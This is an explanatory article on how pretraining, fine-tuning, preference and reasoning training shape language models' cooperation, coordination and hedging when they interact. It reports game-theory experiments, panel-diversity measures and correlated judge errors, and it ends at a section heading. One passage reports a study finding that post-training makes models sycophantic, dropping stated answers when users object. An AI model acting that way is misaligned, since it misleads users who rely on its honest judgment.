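# How training objectives and data change the way language models behave with one another

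## How language models are trained and how their interactions are tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most people use a single model as a chatbot, but companies also run models as agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. These agents interact with each other, for example to negotiate a price or divide up a programming job, and one agent's actions affect another's outcome.

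Models behave very differently in these encounters. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on the same set of games. In games that reward selfishness in the short run, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models differ in developer, size and training, so the gap alone cannot show what caused it. Training is an obvious possible cause, because it determines which texts a model imitates and which answers are rewarded.

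### From raw text to a finished model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the network so that it gives a high probability to each token that really does come next. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

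where uᵢ is the token to predict, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the network's parameters. Nobody marks any text as good or bad beyond the initial filtering. The model imitates the corpus, its quarrels and contracts included.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

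The data mixture is the proportion of web pages, books, code, mathematics and different languages in the corpus. Developers often change it during the training run, moving from general web text towards mathematics and code. Filters also change the mixture, sometimes by accident. Van Duijn and colleagues note that automatic filters for toxic text can remove ordinary writing in African American English. The mixture matters for interactions because models learn most of what they know about how people deal with one another during pretraining, which is one reason some researchers run the same game in several languages.

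Few developers publish their training mixtures, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for the institute's Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the size of the model. The midtraining data include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Even the model released as "base" has therefore seen some of the material that supposedly sets later versions apart, so comparing it with them does not fully isolate the effects of later training.

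Training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers show the model example answers and train it to imitate them. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the answer's tokens. People used to write most of these examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000, mostly human-written, according to Lambert, whereas the open Tülu 3 recipe (2024) used about a million, mainly generated by other models such as GPT-4o. A model can therefore learn some of its conversational habits from another developer's model.

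Preference training works on comparisons. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, set out the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning that others took over. The objective has two parts:

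maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods reinforce whatever the judge prefers. The judge is now often another AI system, because human comparisons are expensive.

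Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. The program might return +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. The "group" is a batch of answers from a single model, with no interaction between them. Models trained this way learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous and used relatively little compute for it. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

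Developers can also train a reasoning model more cheaply through reasoning distillation, in which a student model trains on chains of thought written by a stronger teacher. The student learns to copy the teacher's way of reasoning, without a checker having to reward the student itself. By 2026, several developers were training multiple specialised teachers and then merging their skills into one student. Moonshot used nine such teachers for Kimi K3.

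The term reasoning model covers models trained either way, and an instruction-tuned model is one that has learned to follow instructions without this extra stage. The two categories can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues used a single base model to build a Think version that reasons at length, an Instruct version that answers directly, and an RL-Zero version trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or preference training. Their Instruct model was also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but without the long reasoning.

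### What the training signal leaves out

Nearly all of these methods score one model's answer, taken by itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning an action changes the state of the world, and the agent has to live with the new state. Lambert points out that the standard set-up for language models removes this: a prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes a completion, the completion gets one score, and the episode ends. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives the usual objective as

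J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with R(x, y) between 0 and 1

and there is no second player anywhere in it. If y would have cost somebody else money, that counts only when a judge happens to mind.

Post-training data contain long conversations, and the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct include exchanges of several turns. But the other party in these conversations is a user who wants help, not a player with its own interests who can retaliate, and a model that always gives way to the user may score very well.

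How a model behaves towards other models is mostly a by-product of training for other purposes. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) expected that experience with other agents would remain a small part of training, so models would rely on what their pretraining texts imply about such situations. They listed how each training stage affects these interactions as an open question. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) still describes models as pretrained in isolation, with no experience of genuine multi-party interaction.

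Some methods do train models to interact with other agents. *MARO* (2026) lets several agents play out a social situation, checks which of them reached their own objectives, and distributes that final result as rewards across each agent's steps. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains an agent in two coupled parts, one that infers what the other agents privately know and one that uses those inferences to plan. However, according to *Large Language Models over Networks*, an agent that practises against a fixed partner tends to learn to act independently instead of adapting, while agents that train together assume a fixed team. Neither arrangement prepares a model for unfamiliar agents, which are mostly what it will meet on an open network.

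### Copies, mixed groups and scripted partners

The easiest experiment to run is self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. In machine learning, "self-play" more often means a way of training, as it does in *EpiAgent*. Self-play experiments are well suited to questions about training stages. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used them to trace how cooperation changes from stage to stage in seven series of open models. Each series had a base version, an SFT version and a version with further preference or reward training, and each version played copies of itself for 200 rounds.

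Liu and colleagues describe a limitation of this design. Replacing the base version with the SFT version changes the player and all its partners, and soon their shared history as well. If cooperation falls, the new version may be more likely to defect for its own gain, or it may only be quicker to retaliate after a single defection, which sets off further retaliation among the copies. To distinguish between these explanations, they also gave different versions the same record of past rounds and compared their next moves.

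A mixed group contains different models, and its results can be very different from those of self-play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four instruction-tuned models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, asking only for the name of an action. When paired with copies of themselves, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time. Each larger model's cooperation collapsed when it was paired with Llama-3-8B, though two larger models paired together kept cooperating. Judged by self-play scores alone, the three larger models would have seemed to cooperate unconditionally.

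A third option is a partner whose strategy the researchers write in advance. Some of these partners always cooperate or always defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, while grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Such partners are best for measuring reciprocity, the tendency to base one's own cooperation on how the partner has behaved, because every model faces the same strategy. However, they are rather unlike the partners a deployed agent will have. Affonso used all three designs, with 51,906 trials over 38 games. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) puts models and classical strategies into one tournament and repeats each pairing with 20 random seeds, since the same model can choose differently on a second run.

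Prompt wording can distort the results of any of these designs. The perfect cooperation that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos saw disappeared when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels and kept the payoffs the same, so at least in those models, the cooperation was a response to the words. Affonso's prompts use arbitrary letters for the options and vary them at random, which makes the high cooperation rates there harder to attribute to wording.

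### The prisoner's dilemma

In these experiments, cooperation means choosing what benefits the group even though the chooser would gain more by choosing otherwise. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of this. Two players choose at the same time, and each cell below gives the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
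| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional names: temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker's payoff (S = 0). Affonso uses these numbers, as do Lekeas and Stamatopoulos. In a single round, defection earns more whatever the partner does, with 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Each player then gets 1 point, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

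Repetition changes the sum. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, and that the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 once. From then on the partner defects for ever, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 point a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ 0.5. In general the threshold is

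δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ = 0.4, the cooperator expects 5 points and the defector about 5.7. With δ = 0.99, the cooperator expects 300 and the defector 104. Delaying defection does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in whichever round they defect.

Above the threshold, lasting cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two players who both expect defection still do best to defect at any δ, and against a partner who always cooperates, defection earns 5 a round indefinitely. Whether a low cooperation rate is a mistake therefore depends on the partner. Liu and colleagues tell their models that another round follows with a probability of 99 per cent. In their three-player version of the dilemma, each player may incur a cost c to give a benefit b to both others, so the threshold is c/(2b). In their main results, the threshold is highest, at about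 0.91, in the setting with the lowest benefit relative to cost. This is still below 99 per cent, so when copies of a model fail to sustain cooperation under those rules, it is not because the incentives rule it out.

In theory, a known last round removes the incentive to cooperate. If both players know that round ten is the last, nothing they do there can be punished later, so both defect. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People follow it only in part, and Affonso cites final-round cooperation of 10 to 20 per cent among human players. Models vary more. In ten-round games with an announced end, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then dropped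 to zero, and GPT-5 Nano never exceeded 2.7 per cent.

Gemini's pattern resembles that of a player who builds a reputation in order to exploit it. Claude could keep cooperating because it treats cooperation as an end in itself or because it never applies backward induction, and Affonso's design cannot distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues avoid the issue by stopping after 200 rounds without announcing the limit beforehand. Cooperation rates from games with an announced end and from open-ended games measure different things, even when the payoffs match.

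### Public goods

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each of n players receives an endowment e and contributes some part cᵢ of it to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and everyone gets an equal share, contributors or not:

payoffᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/n) · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

In a game with r = 2, four players start with 10 points each. If all contribute everything, the pool of 40 doubles to 80 and each player receives 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pool of 30 doubles to 60 and everyone receives 15. The three contributors end with 15 points, while the fourth player ends with 25, having kept the original 10. The fourth player is free riding, which means taking a share of a common good without contributing to it.

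The result depends on r/n, the amount a player gets back from each point contributed. In the example it is one half, so the giver loses half a point for every point contributed, while the group as a whole gains one. The dilemma exists whenever r lies between 1 and n. Liu and colleagues vary r/n from 0.4 to 0.8 to see how much models respond to the giver's loss. If the three partners stop contributing for good after the first betrayal, the continuation threshold in the example is (25 − 20) / (25 − 10), or one third. By this measure, cooperation looks easier to sustain than in the two-player game, but a player who withholds a contribution to punish one free rider hurts the faithful contributors just as much.

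### The stag hunt and coordination

Coordination is a different problem, in which players need to choose actions that fit together and nobody gains from a mismatch. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, as in the version that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use, and, for illustration, that a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does and hunting stag alone yields 0. If one hunter goes for the stag, the other does best by joining, which yields 4 rather than 3, so neither is tempted to betray the other. If one goes for the hare, the other does best by hunting hare too, which yields 3 rather than 0. Hunting stag together and both hunting hare are therefore both Nash equilibria. The first yields more, but hunting hare is safer. Hunting stag makes sense only if a player thinks the other is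 at least 75% likely to join.

The obstacle is doubt about the other player, not greed. Copies of one model have an advantage here because they tend to make the same choice in the same position. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, all four models settled on one of the two equilibria in nearly every round of self-play when the prompt asked only for an action. This included the small model that defected throughout the prisoner's dilemma.

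Skill at one kind of game therefore does little to predict skill at the other. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. Among the newer models in Affonso's study, coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 0.015 to 0.715 on the same scale.

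Not every study separates cooperation from coordination. Liu and colleagues include an assurance game, which is a stag hunt for larger groups. Each player either takes a sure payoff or joins a project that pays a fraction λ more if enough others join and nothing if they do not. Joining is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 71 per cent for λ = 0.4 and 95 per cent for λ = 0.05. Liu and colleagues count joining as cooperation and average it with five other games. But a player gains nothing by staying out once enough others are in, so one sixth of that average measures coordination.

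## Training recipe, model family, architecture and thinking mode as sources of difference

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, the two extremes in Affonso's games, differ in several ways at once, as do most pairs of models that researchers compare. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will deal with others, or to pick several models for a panel, needs to know which of those differences affect behavior.

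### What a family name covers

A model family is a provider's line of models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. A model's size is its number of parameters, so Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion. Its architecture is the design of the network. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks, called experts. The training recipe is the combination of algorithm, data, curation and output format used in post-training. Thinking mode is a run-time setting that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

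A family name combines differences in training recipe, architecture and thinking mode, and sometimes it is unclear which name applies. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Meta's Llama base model on reasoning text from its own R1 model, so the result could be classed as a DeepSeek model by provider or a Llama model by base.

A small change to the prompt can greatly change how the same model behaves. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in social games. One model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the two actions in the opposite order.

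### Four recipes on one base model

In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate these properties. They took posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write to one another. One model replied to a post, then another model read both and added its own reply. They generated 940,000 of these exchanges, which they call chains, with 11 open models from four families, none larger than nine billion parameters. For a controlled comparison between families, they used one instruction-tuned model of similar size from each.

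A further 1.6 million chains used four models built on the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. One was Meta's instruction-tuned version. Two were Tülu-3-DPO, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu-3-RLVR, which is the same model after more reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The fourth was DeepSeek's distilled model, R1-Distill. Each model replied to itself and to the other three, on 100,000 posts per pairing. Since all four share a base, neither size nor architecture can explain differences between them.

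The main outcome was hedging, or softening a claim. A program counted a reply as hedged if its last paragraph contained at least one of 18 phrases, including "perhaps", "might", "I think" and "not sure". Zhang and colleagues also counted phrases for challenging the previous speaker and for repairing a misunderstanding, but those two counts agreed with an AI judge's labels barely more often than chance.

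To compare two partners, the researchers looked at how the same model replied to the same post after each of them. Let b be the number of posts where it hedged only after partner A, c the number where it hedged only after partner B, and n the number of posts. The difference in hedging rates is

Δ = (b − c) / n

With 1,000 posts, b = 250 and c = 70, the difference is 18 percentage points. Posts where the model hedged both times or neither time cancel out. If the partner made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Pairing the replies removes the effect of differences between posts. With so many posts, even small effects are statistically significant (about half of the contrasts were), so the size of a difference is more informative than its significance.

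These are the hedging rates for the four Llama models:

| Model replying | After Meta's version | After Tülu-DPO | After Tülu-RLVR | After R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta's version** | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| **Tülu-DPO** | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **Tülu-RLVR** | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| **R1-Distill** | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself but in only 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. This gap of 18.22 percentage points is the study's headline result. In the controlled comparison between families, the largest significant hedging gap was 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's training recipe predicts its conversational behaviour better than its family does.

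The table supports a narrower version of that claim. The other three models shifted by only 6 to 8 points depending on their partner, about as much as the largest gap between families, so the excess comes entirely from R1-Distill. The replies written before any partner had spoken also do not clearly show that recipe matters more than family. Judged by their last paragraphs, these replies differed by up to 19.5 points between recipes and up to 23.4 between families.

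A model's own training recipe makes a clear difference. For instance, after the same first reply, written by Meta's version, Meta's version hedged twice as often as R1-Distill. The two models share a base, so post-training must have caused this difference, but the experiment can't isolate the effects of algorithm, data, curation and format because all four changed together.

### Did the second model read the first one's reasoning?

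R1-Distill writes out its reasoning before it replies, and this reasoning is full of hedging. Hedging phrases appear in 93.3 per cent of its replies when the reasoning is included, but in only 22.2 per cent of last paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the last paragraphs, but they do not describe removing the reasoning from the first reply before the second model read it.

If the reasoning stayed in the replies, the main result has a simpler explanation. R1-Distill learned from long passages of hesitant reasoning, so a partner's reply in that style may have prompted it to continue in the same way. The 0.34 would then reflect the style of the reply rather than special treatment of a copy of itself. R1-Distill's replies did not generally make other models hedge more, though. Meta's version hedged no more after R1-Distill than after its own copy, and the two Tülu models hedged at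 or near their lowest rates. The explanation therefore requires R1-Distill to be unusually sensitive to reasoning text, which is plausible given its training.

The length limit may have added to the problem. Each model could write at most 300 tokens, which is very little for a model that reasons at length. Under this limit, Qwen3 in thinking mode produced reasoning but no reply in roughly 16 to 33 per cent of its chains, and the researchers excluded these chains. They report almost no such cases in the Llama experiment. Either R1-Distill reasoned more briefly, or the scoring sometimes counted unfinished reasoning as a reply.

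Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a system prompt telling every model to act as a "thoughtful skeptic", and R1-Distill's replies still varied by 14.79 points depending on the partner. This rules out the empty system prompt as the cause, but not the reasoning text. Repeating the experiment with the second model seeing only the first model's last paragraph would show whether the reasoning text is the cause.

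### How far the result extends

The hedging count is not very reliable on the corpus that matters most, the four Llama models. The researchers compared the count with labels from an AI judge, Qwen2.5-14B, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.38 for the Llama models, compared with 0.70 for the four families. Pairing cancels out errors that affect both conditions equally, but not errors that are more frequent after one partner than after another, as they would be if reasoning leaked into the last paragraph.

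The partner effect did not recur with a different base model. Zhang and colleagues ran 400,000 chains with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one of them distilled from R1. The distilled version hedged in 19 to 20% of its replies, whichever partner it had. The hedging count was even less reliable in this experiment, with a kappa of 0.14, so it may have missed an effect.

By contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini hedged 6 to 7 points less than GPT-4o, so reasoning training does not always shift hedging in the same direction. OpenAI has not said whether the two share a base model, which makes this comparison a weaker test of the training recipe's effect than the Llama experiment.

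All the chains were in English and stopped after two replies, and the open models were far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The differences might grow or disappear over a longer exchange.

Other research supports the idea that conversational habits diverge during post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers five open families, reports that base models already weigh a claim by who makes it, and that post-training adds a tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects. The strength of this tendency varies by training recipe. The other party in those tests is a user, not another model.

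### Building a diverse panel

Developers often combine several models in a panel to judge answers or debate a question, and a common rule is to take one model per family. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this really produces variety. For each model, they recorded how often its first replies contained each combination of hedging, challenge and repair phrases. They then measured how far apart two models' distributions, P and Q, were with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

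JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 when two models behave identically and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they never behave alike.

A panel of instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models had an average divergence of 0.034. A panel of three Llama models trained with different recipes (Meta's version, Tülu-DPO and R1-Distill) reached 0.251, more than seven times as much. Replacing R1-Distill with Tülu-RLVR lowered the figure to 0.005, far below that of the three-family panel. This drop is unsurprising, since Tülu-DPO and Tülu-RLVR are successive stages of one recipe. The variety in the first Llama panel came from including the distilled model rather than from mixing recipes alone.

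Even that variety may be largely visible reasoning. Two models that hedge in 20 and 40 per cent of replies, and are otherwise identical, have a divergence of only about 0.035. In the last paragraphs of first replies, recipes differed in hedging by at most 19.5 points, and the other phrases were rarer. The divergence of 0.251 therefore probably comes from whole replies, including the reasoning.

The comparison does not test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not give the panels any questions to judge, and they describe the measure as a diagnostic of surface style. Panel members that hedge at different rates could still make the same mistakes.

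Models in debates report more disagreement when they come from different families. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of 2026 models discuss 50 opinion questions. When told to stress-test each other's positions, pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra copies reported leaning towards disagreement in 12.0 per cent of replies, compared with 23.0 per cent for different GPT-5.6 models and 43.7 per cent for pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. But members of every type of committee kept their original answer in more than 92 per cent of comparisons. The mixed committees also differed in size and training recipe, so family may not explain the extra disagreement.

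### Different models, similar mistakes

The case for diverse panels rests on the hope that when one model is wrong, another will be right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to test this. Their measure compares how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so if their errors were independent:

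κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how accurate each model is, so two strong models do not count as similar just because both are usually right. Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option. A score of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which the researchers suggest may be because developers use similar instruction data. They also found that each of nine judge models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after they controlled for accuracy.

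*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing. Being from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

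These findings don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because style and error are different things. In both cases, though, different family names turn out to be a poor guarantee of variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out why changing families helps so little. Suppose that two models check false claims and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

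p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this joint error rate only to 8.2 per cent. Lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues took similar measurements in 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, joint errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

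Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judge models. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never have been.

### Thinking mode and size

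Thinking mode should be the easiest property to isolate, because switching it on or off leaves the weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that doing so in Qwen3-8B shifted hedging in first replies by 6.6 points. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shift was under 3 points and not statistically significant. Both effects are much smaller than the gap for R1-Distill, which could come from that model's training or from the reasoning it writes at run time. These causes can't be separated in R1-Distill because it always has both.

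Thinking mode also means different things for different providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) toggled it in five frontier models and found that the lowest setting in Gemini 3 Flash still involves a little reasoning. "On" and "off" therefore don't correspond to the same amounts of computation across providers.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) provide the broadest evidence on cooperation in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six group games, and scored the results from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the outcome of purely selfish play). A tenfold increase in model size lowered the score by 0.058, towards the group's best outcome. Thinking variants scored 0.021 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.067 to 0.110, so the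 data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. That comparison also mixes thinking mode with reasoning training, since some of the variants are separately trained models.

Model family still mattered after the researchers accounted for size. The standard deviation between families was 0.084, larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in size. This family effect includes everything the statistical model left out, such as training data and recipe. The results are correlations, because the researchers did not vary size or family while holding everything else fixed.

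Size has no consistent effect elsewhere. In *CoopEval* (2026), all the models, large and small, reasoning and non-reasoning, defected throughout the plain social dilemmas. Size sometimes matters because larger models are more capable. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) exposed twelve models to a unanimous but wrong majority. Size strongly predicted whether a model could solve a task alone (a rank correlation of 0.95) but did not significantly predict conformity, though larger models conformed less on tasks they could solve.

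The make-up of the group also affects how persuasive a model is. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that larger models were more persuasive overall than smaller ones from the same family, but most of this advantage came from groups of identical models. In mixed groups, smaller Llama and Gemma models were at least as influential as larger ones, although smaller Qwen models had little influence on large Qwen judges.

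### Architecture

No study appears to have isolated the effect of architecture on how models interact. The 41 models that Kumar and colleagues studied include both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but their analysis does not compare the two types. Kim and colleagues report an effect of architecture on errors on test questions, not on interaction, and models with the same architecture often also share base weights.

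The closest evidence comes from a small comparison by Goel and colleagues. Most language models are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one. Mamba, a state-space model, instead carries a running summary forward. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has released Falcon3 models of both kinds at seven billion parameters, and Goel and colleagues compared their errors with those of similarly accurate Llama and Mistral transformers:

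| Models compared | Similarity of base models | Similarity of instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among base models, the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba are the most alike despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues infer that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among instruction-tuned models, however, the Falcon transformer resembles Llama and Mistral more than Falcon Mamba, which fits this inference less well. Since the researchers matched the models by accuracy and not by training data, neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture.

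*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) also suggests that training data is a source of difference. It finds that the two architectures move information differently, but the features they learn depend on the statistics of their training text.

Controlled comparisons of dense and mixture-of-experts models have measured only performance. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares task results. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) trained tiny Greek and English models from matched random seeds. Replacing dense blocks with experts improved text prediction in both languages on every seed. The number of parameters used per token stayed almost the same, but the total more than tripled, so even this comparison changes size along with design. To learn whether architecture affects cooperation or conversation, researchers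 would have to give such matched models the same post-training and then let them interact.

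## Cooperation before and after instruction tuning and preference training

Comparing successive versions of one model is the cleanest way to see how post-training affects cooperation, because the versions share a family, size and architecture. Liu and colleagues compared versions in seven series of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-3, SmolLM2, Zephyr, Tülu-3, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. Each series has a base version, an SFT version and a third version they call Aligned, which was trained further with DPO in four series, RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and GRPO in DeepSeekMath.

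Copies of each version played seven games under 84 combinations of payoffs, with ten runs of 200 rounds per combination. Each copy wrote a short rationale before picking an action. The copies could see the last two rounds in half of the runs and the last forty in the other half.

### What a longer record does

A longer record gives a player more evidence that its partner is reliable, but it also keeps old defections visible. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already found that showing models more past rounds often lowers cooperation, an effect it calls the memory curse. *COOPSHIFT* examines at which stage of training this effect gets worse.

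Let p(L) be the share of cooperative choices when L past rounds are visible. For a training stage s, the history change is

H(s) = p(40) − p(2)

and the difference between two stages s and t is

K(s, t) = H(s) − H(t)

Suppose a base version cooperates in 60 per cent of choices with two visible rounds and 59 per cent with forty, while the SFT version goes from 50 to 42 per cent. Then H is −1 point for the base version and −8 for the SFT version, and K is −7. K measures the difference between the two declines, not the SFT version's lower starting rate.

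These are the actual averages over the six games with two possible actions. With seven series, the 95 per cent interval is the mean ± 2.45 × SD/√7, where SD is the standard deviation across the series.

| | Mean (points) | SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H, base** | −1.17 | 3.92 | −4.8 to 2.5 |
| **H, SFT** | −8.11 | 5.46 | −13.2 to −3.1 |
| **H, Aligned** | −10.93 | 6.40 | −16.8 to −5.0 |
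| **K, SFT against base** | −6.93 | 7.30 | −13.7 to −0.2 |
| **K, Aligned against base** | −9.76 | 7.47 | −16.7 to −2.9 |
| **K, Aligned against SFT** | −2.82 | 4.37 | −6.9 to 1.2 |

About 70 per cent of the added decline (6.93 of 9.76 points) is present after SFT. The step from SFT to Aligned adds a little more on average, but its interval includes zero. The interval for the SFT result only just excludes zero, because the model series differ so much. SmolLM2's base version showed no change, while its SFT version fell by 16.1 points. InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern, with a fall of 7.6 points in the base version and only 2.3 in the SFT version.

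### Cooperation levels by game

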